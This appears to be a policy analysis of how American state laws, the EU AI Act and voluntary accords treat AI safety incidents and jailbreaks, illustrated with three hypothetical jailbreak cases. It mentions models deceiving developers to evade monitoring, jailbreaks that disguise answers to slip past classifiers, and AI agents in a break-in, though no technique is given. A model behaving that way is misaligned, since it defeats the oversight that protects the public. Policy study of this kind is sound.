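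The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Two similar laws take effect on January 1, 2027: New York's RAISE Act, whose final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In the European Union, the AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most powerful models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them.

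| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Since August 2, 2025 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same | The same | A "serious incident" |
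| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Public? | No, apart from a yearly anonymised summary | No, apart from a yearly summary from 2028 | No, apart from a yearly summary from 2029 | No |

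In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### What counts as an incident in American law

New York and Illinois took their definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word from California. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
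2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Misuse normally comes under the second kind. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with "no meaningful human oversight"; or evading the control of its developer or user. On the most natural reading,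 a developer has to report misuse only after harm on this scale has happened.

The condition about human oversight excludes much of the cyber misuse that developers have found so far. In the ShinyHunters thefts, for example, AI agents did nearly all the work in one wave, but criminals ran the operation. A developer could argue that the agents were under human supervision, so it did not have to report the thefts, however large the losses.

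The fourth kind of incident requires no harm, so the legislators accepted that some dangers should be reported before anyone is hurt. However, they applied this to misalignment and not to misuse. A typical jailbreak does not qualify because the model must deceive its developer, and in a jailbreak it is usually a person who deceives the model. Jailbreaks that make a model disguise its answers so that the classifiers miss them may be an exception. The definition does not require the model to act on its own initiative, so a regulator could argue that such a jailbreak qualifies if someone uses it outside a test.

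Information that is publicly available in a similar form does not count towards a catastrophic risk. Similarly, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero on Anthropic's severity scale. For the exclusion to apply, however, the public source must be something other than a foundation model, the broad category that includes chatbots. A developer therefore could not use the exclusion by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answers, an argument that was a large part of Anthropic's defence in June. This condition also prevents two companies from each treating the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool.

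The penalties are modest. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. These fines apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the three laws set no fine for them if they don't.

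### New York's rulemaking and Illinois's audits

New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The law lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. New York might therefore be able to require reports of serious jailbreaks without passing another law, though developers could object that the legislature deliberately limited the reporting duty to incidents.

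Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a copy and send the same copy to the state, with redactions for such things as trade secrets and security.

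The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework and the law's disclosure rules, but need not try to jailbreak the model. The audit could still improve how developers handle jailbreaks, because all three states require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to fix universal jailbreaks within a week, the auditor could check whether it had, and the Attorney General could seek a fine if it had not. The auditor would have less to check at a company that made no such promise.

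Federal policy could weaken these laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Each of the three laws lets developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, once the state has designated one. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required outside audits.

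### The European Union's duties

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of these models must carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death can therefore make an incident reportable, whereas the American laws generally set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in cases of misuse.

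The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the deadlines. A provider that signs the Code has two days to make a first report about disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Code is voluntary, but EU authorities accept it as an adequate way to comply with the Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A provider that hasn't signed must still report incidents and show in some other way that it meets its obligations.

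The Code can also bring a weakness to the authorities' attention without an incident. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and how they have reduced them, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes. They must update it if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case for considering the risks acceptable. A universal jailbreak that defeats a model's biology safeguards could well do that. But the developer is the first to judge whether it does, and a company that has just released a model has an obvious reason to decide that its case still holds.

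Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing these duties on August 2, 2026. Its powers include requesting information, demanding access to a model and recalling it.

### Three jailbreaks under each law

Suppose a universal jailbreak gets a frontier model to give expert help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the first of three cases, a contractor finds it before release, and the developer has only partly fixed it by launch. In the second, an outside researcher reports it after release, and nobody knows of any harm. In the third, criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computer network, directing the model's work throughout. One patient dies, and the damage comes to $200 million.

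| Case | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Found before release | No incident report. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model. | No incident report. A signatory's report to the AI Office should cover the weakness if it affects the risk assessment. |
| Reported after release, no known harm | No report | No incident report, but a signatory may have to update its earlier report |
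| Used against the hospital | Probably no report | Probably a report within ten days because of the death, or two if the disruption qualifies |

In the first case, the American laws give the public some information, but not necessarily the important part. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It can do this in the system card and does not have to list individual jailbreaks. But it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A developer could face a fine if it wrote that testers had found no universal jailbreak when it knew the contractor had found one. It would probably argue that the technique did not meet its own definition of "universal". The same question arose over UK AISI's attack on Fable 5.

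The contractor might want to warn the government directly. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. Both laws refer to employees, so a contractor bound by a confidentiality agreement may not have the same protection. New York's law has no whistleblower provision of its own.

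The gap matters most in the second case. If the researcher's method had leaked and thousands of people were using it to ask about pathogens, the developer would still not have to tell any of the three states. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger would not apply, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. Members of the public can also send reports to the states, but only about the same narrow category of incident. California's deadline would be too slow for some jailbreaks even if the law covered them. In June, for example, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 just three days after its release.

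In the third case, the attack falls outside the American definition because the death toll and damage are too low and the criminals supervised the model. If they had instead used the model's help to release a pathogen that seriously injured 60 people, all three states would require a report. The threshold for harm is much lower under European law, but a developer can report an attack only if it learns that its model was involved. Learning this may take a long time when the attackers use a stolen account or buy access from a reseller.

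### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. On December 3, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

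The companies also plan to publish a roadmap for technical controls in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of 2026, according to 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). Another deadline, in January, concerns reviews by company boards, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

These deadlines are much earlier than those in Illinois, which gives companies until 2028 to begin audits. But Illinois regulates the auditor's independence, requires publication and can fine a company that skips the audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the Accord has no penalties. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to make the Accord binding.

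None of the commitments described in these reports would require a company to tell the government about a jailbreak in any of the three cases. An internal team or auditor might find the jailbreak sooner, or notice that the company had not fixed it. Whether the government then heard about it would depend on other arrangements, such as the voluntary testing agreements with CAISI or Anthropic's promise to report significant jailbreaks.

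### A channel between the United States and China

A jailbreak can also create a danger outside the developer's country. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel connects the two governments and places no duty on developers, so each government can pass on only what it already knows.

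The channel would be most useful in the third case. If criminals in one country used a jailbroken model to attack hospitals in the other, a quick explanation might keep the victim's government from mistaking the attack for a state operation. The channel is less likely to help in the second case, because a government that learns of an unfixed jailbreak in one of its own companies' models has a reason to hide it from a rival whose intelligence services could use it.

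### The case for reporting serious jailbreaks

The main argument for a legal duty to report weaknesses is that governments could then take the steps CNAS proposes, such as warning likely targets, before a weakness causes harm. Voluntary arrangements leave gaps because companies such as SpaceXAI can stay outside the Frontier Model Forum.

A duty to report every universal jailbreak would probably cover too much. UK AISI found one in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, and developers repair many such findings before release. Officials who received every report could easily miss the few that mattered. A narrower duty might apply only when a jailbreak works on a released model, greatly increases what an attacker can do, and has been reproduced by the developer but cannot be repaired within a few days. Most jailbreaks found before release would be left to ordinary testing.

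Such a rule needs a measure of severity, which again raises the problem of developers grading themselves. If there is no independent grader, the law could require developers to send the government a brief notice whenever a credible reporter disputes their grade.

### Leaks

A government database of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. The three states have partly addressed this risk by exempting incident reports from public records requests. They also ask only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and, at least in California and New York, whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A thief could learn from such a report that a weakness existed, but not how to exploit it.

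An agency that wanted to reproduce the jailbreak would need the full technique, and every additional copy increases the risk. Suppose five agencies each held a copy, and each had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

The 2% figure is invented, but the result suggests sending short notices widely but the technique itself to only one agency, one able to test it and keep it secure. The current laws would make this difficult for a developer covered by all of them, because each state has its own recipient. All three also allow officials to share reports with other parts of government.

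### Liability and the records that already exist

Developers may also fear that a report will become evidence against them. The exemptions from public records requests keep reports from journalists and competitors, but none of the three state laws bars the use of a report in a lawsuit. In Illinois, reports go directly to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer for violating the act. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to that state's Attorney General.

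Governments can demand a company's safety records even when the company has no duty to report jailbreaks. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). An internal account of a jailbreak could be relevant to such an investigation if the company had told customers that its safeguards were stronger than it knew them to be.

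California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case concerns the agents' own behaviour rather than a jailbreak, but foreseeability would also be at issue in a lawsuit over a jailbreak. An earlier warning from a tester would help the plaintiff, and evidence that the developer promptly fixed the weakness and told the government would help the defence.

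Mandatory reporting would add less legal risk than it might seem, because investigators can already demand the underlying records. It would still add some, because officials would learn from a report where to look and might otherwise never have asked for those records.

Lawmakers could reduce this risk by barring the use of a timely, honest report as proof of negligence, while still letting plaintiffs prove the facts with other evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, offered much broader protection. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harms only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. This would reward developers for publishing general documents, but they could keep the protection without telling anyone about a particular jailbreak.

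### Whether a duty would discourage testing

If a developer must report a jailbreak once it learns of one, it has a reason to avoid looking for them. Suppose one company pays experts to attack its released model and finds six serious jailbreaks in a year, while another does little testing and finds one. The first would file six reports and might look less safe, even if the second company's model had many more weaknesses. The June directive makes this worry more realistic by showing that a single report could lead to a product being taken off the market for weeks.

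Laws should require testing as well as reporting, so that a company cannot avoid reporting weaknesses by not looking for them. The EU already requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk. American laws require large developers to describe how they use outside testers and to follow that description, which leaves developers more freedom to decide how much testing to do. Officials could also publish the amount of testing behind each company's figures, so that readers would not take a short list of jailbreaks as a sign that a model is secure.

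There is little direct evidence about how developers would respond. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, covers few events that testing would uncover, and will not produce its first public summary until 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have strong reasons to keep testing whatever the reporting rules, since they need to find serious jailbreaks before attackers do. Reporting rules would probably deter testing more at companies that now test little, and among outside researchers if a report led to questions about how they had obtained dangerous answers.
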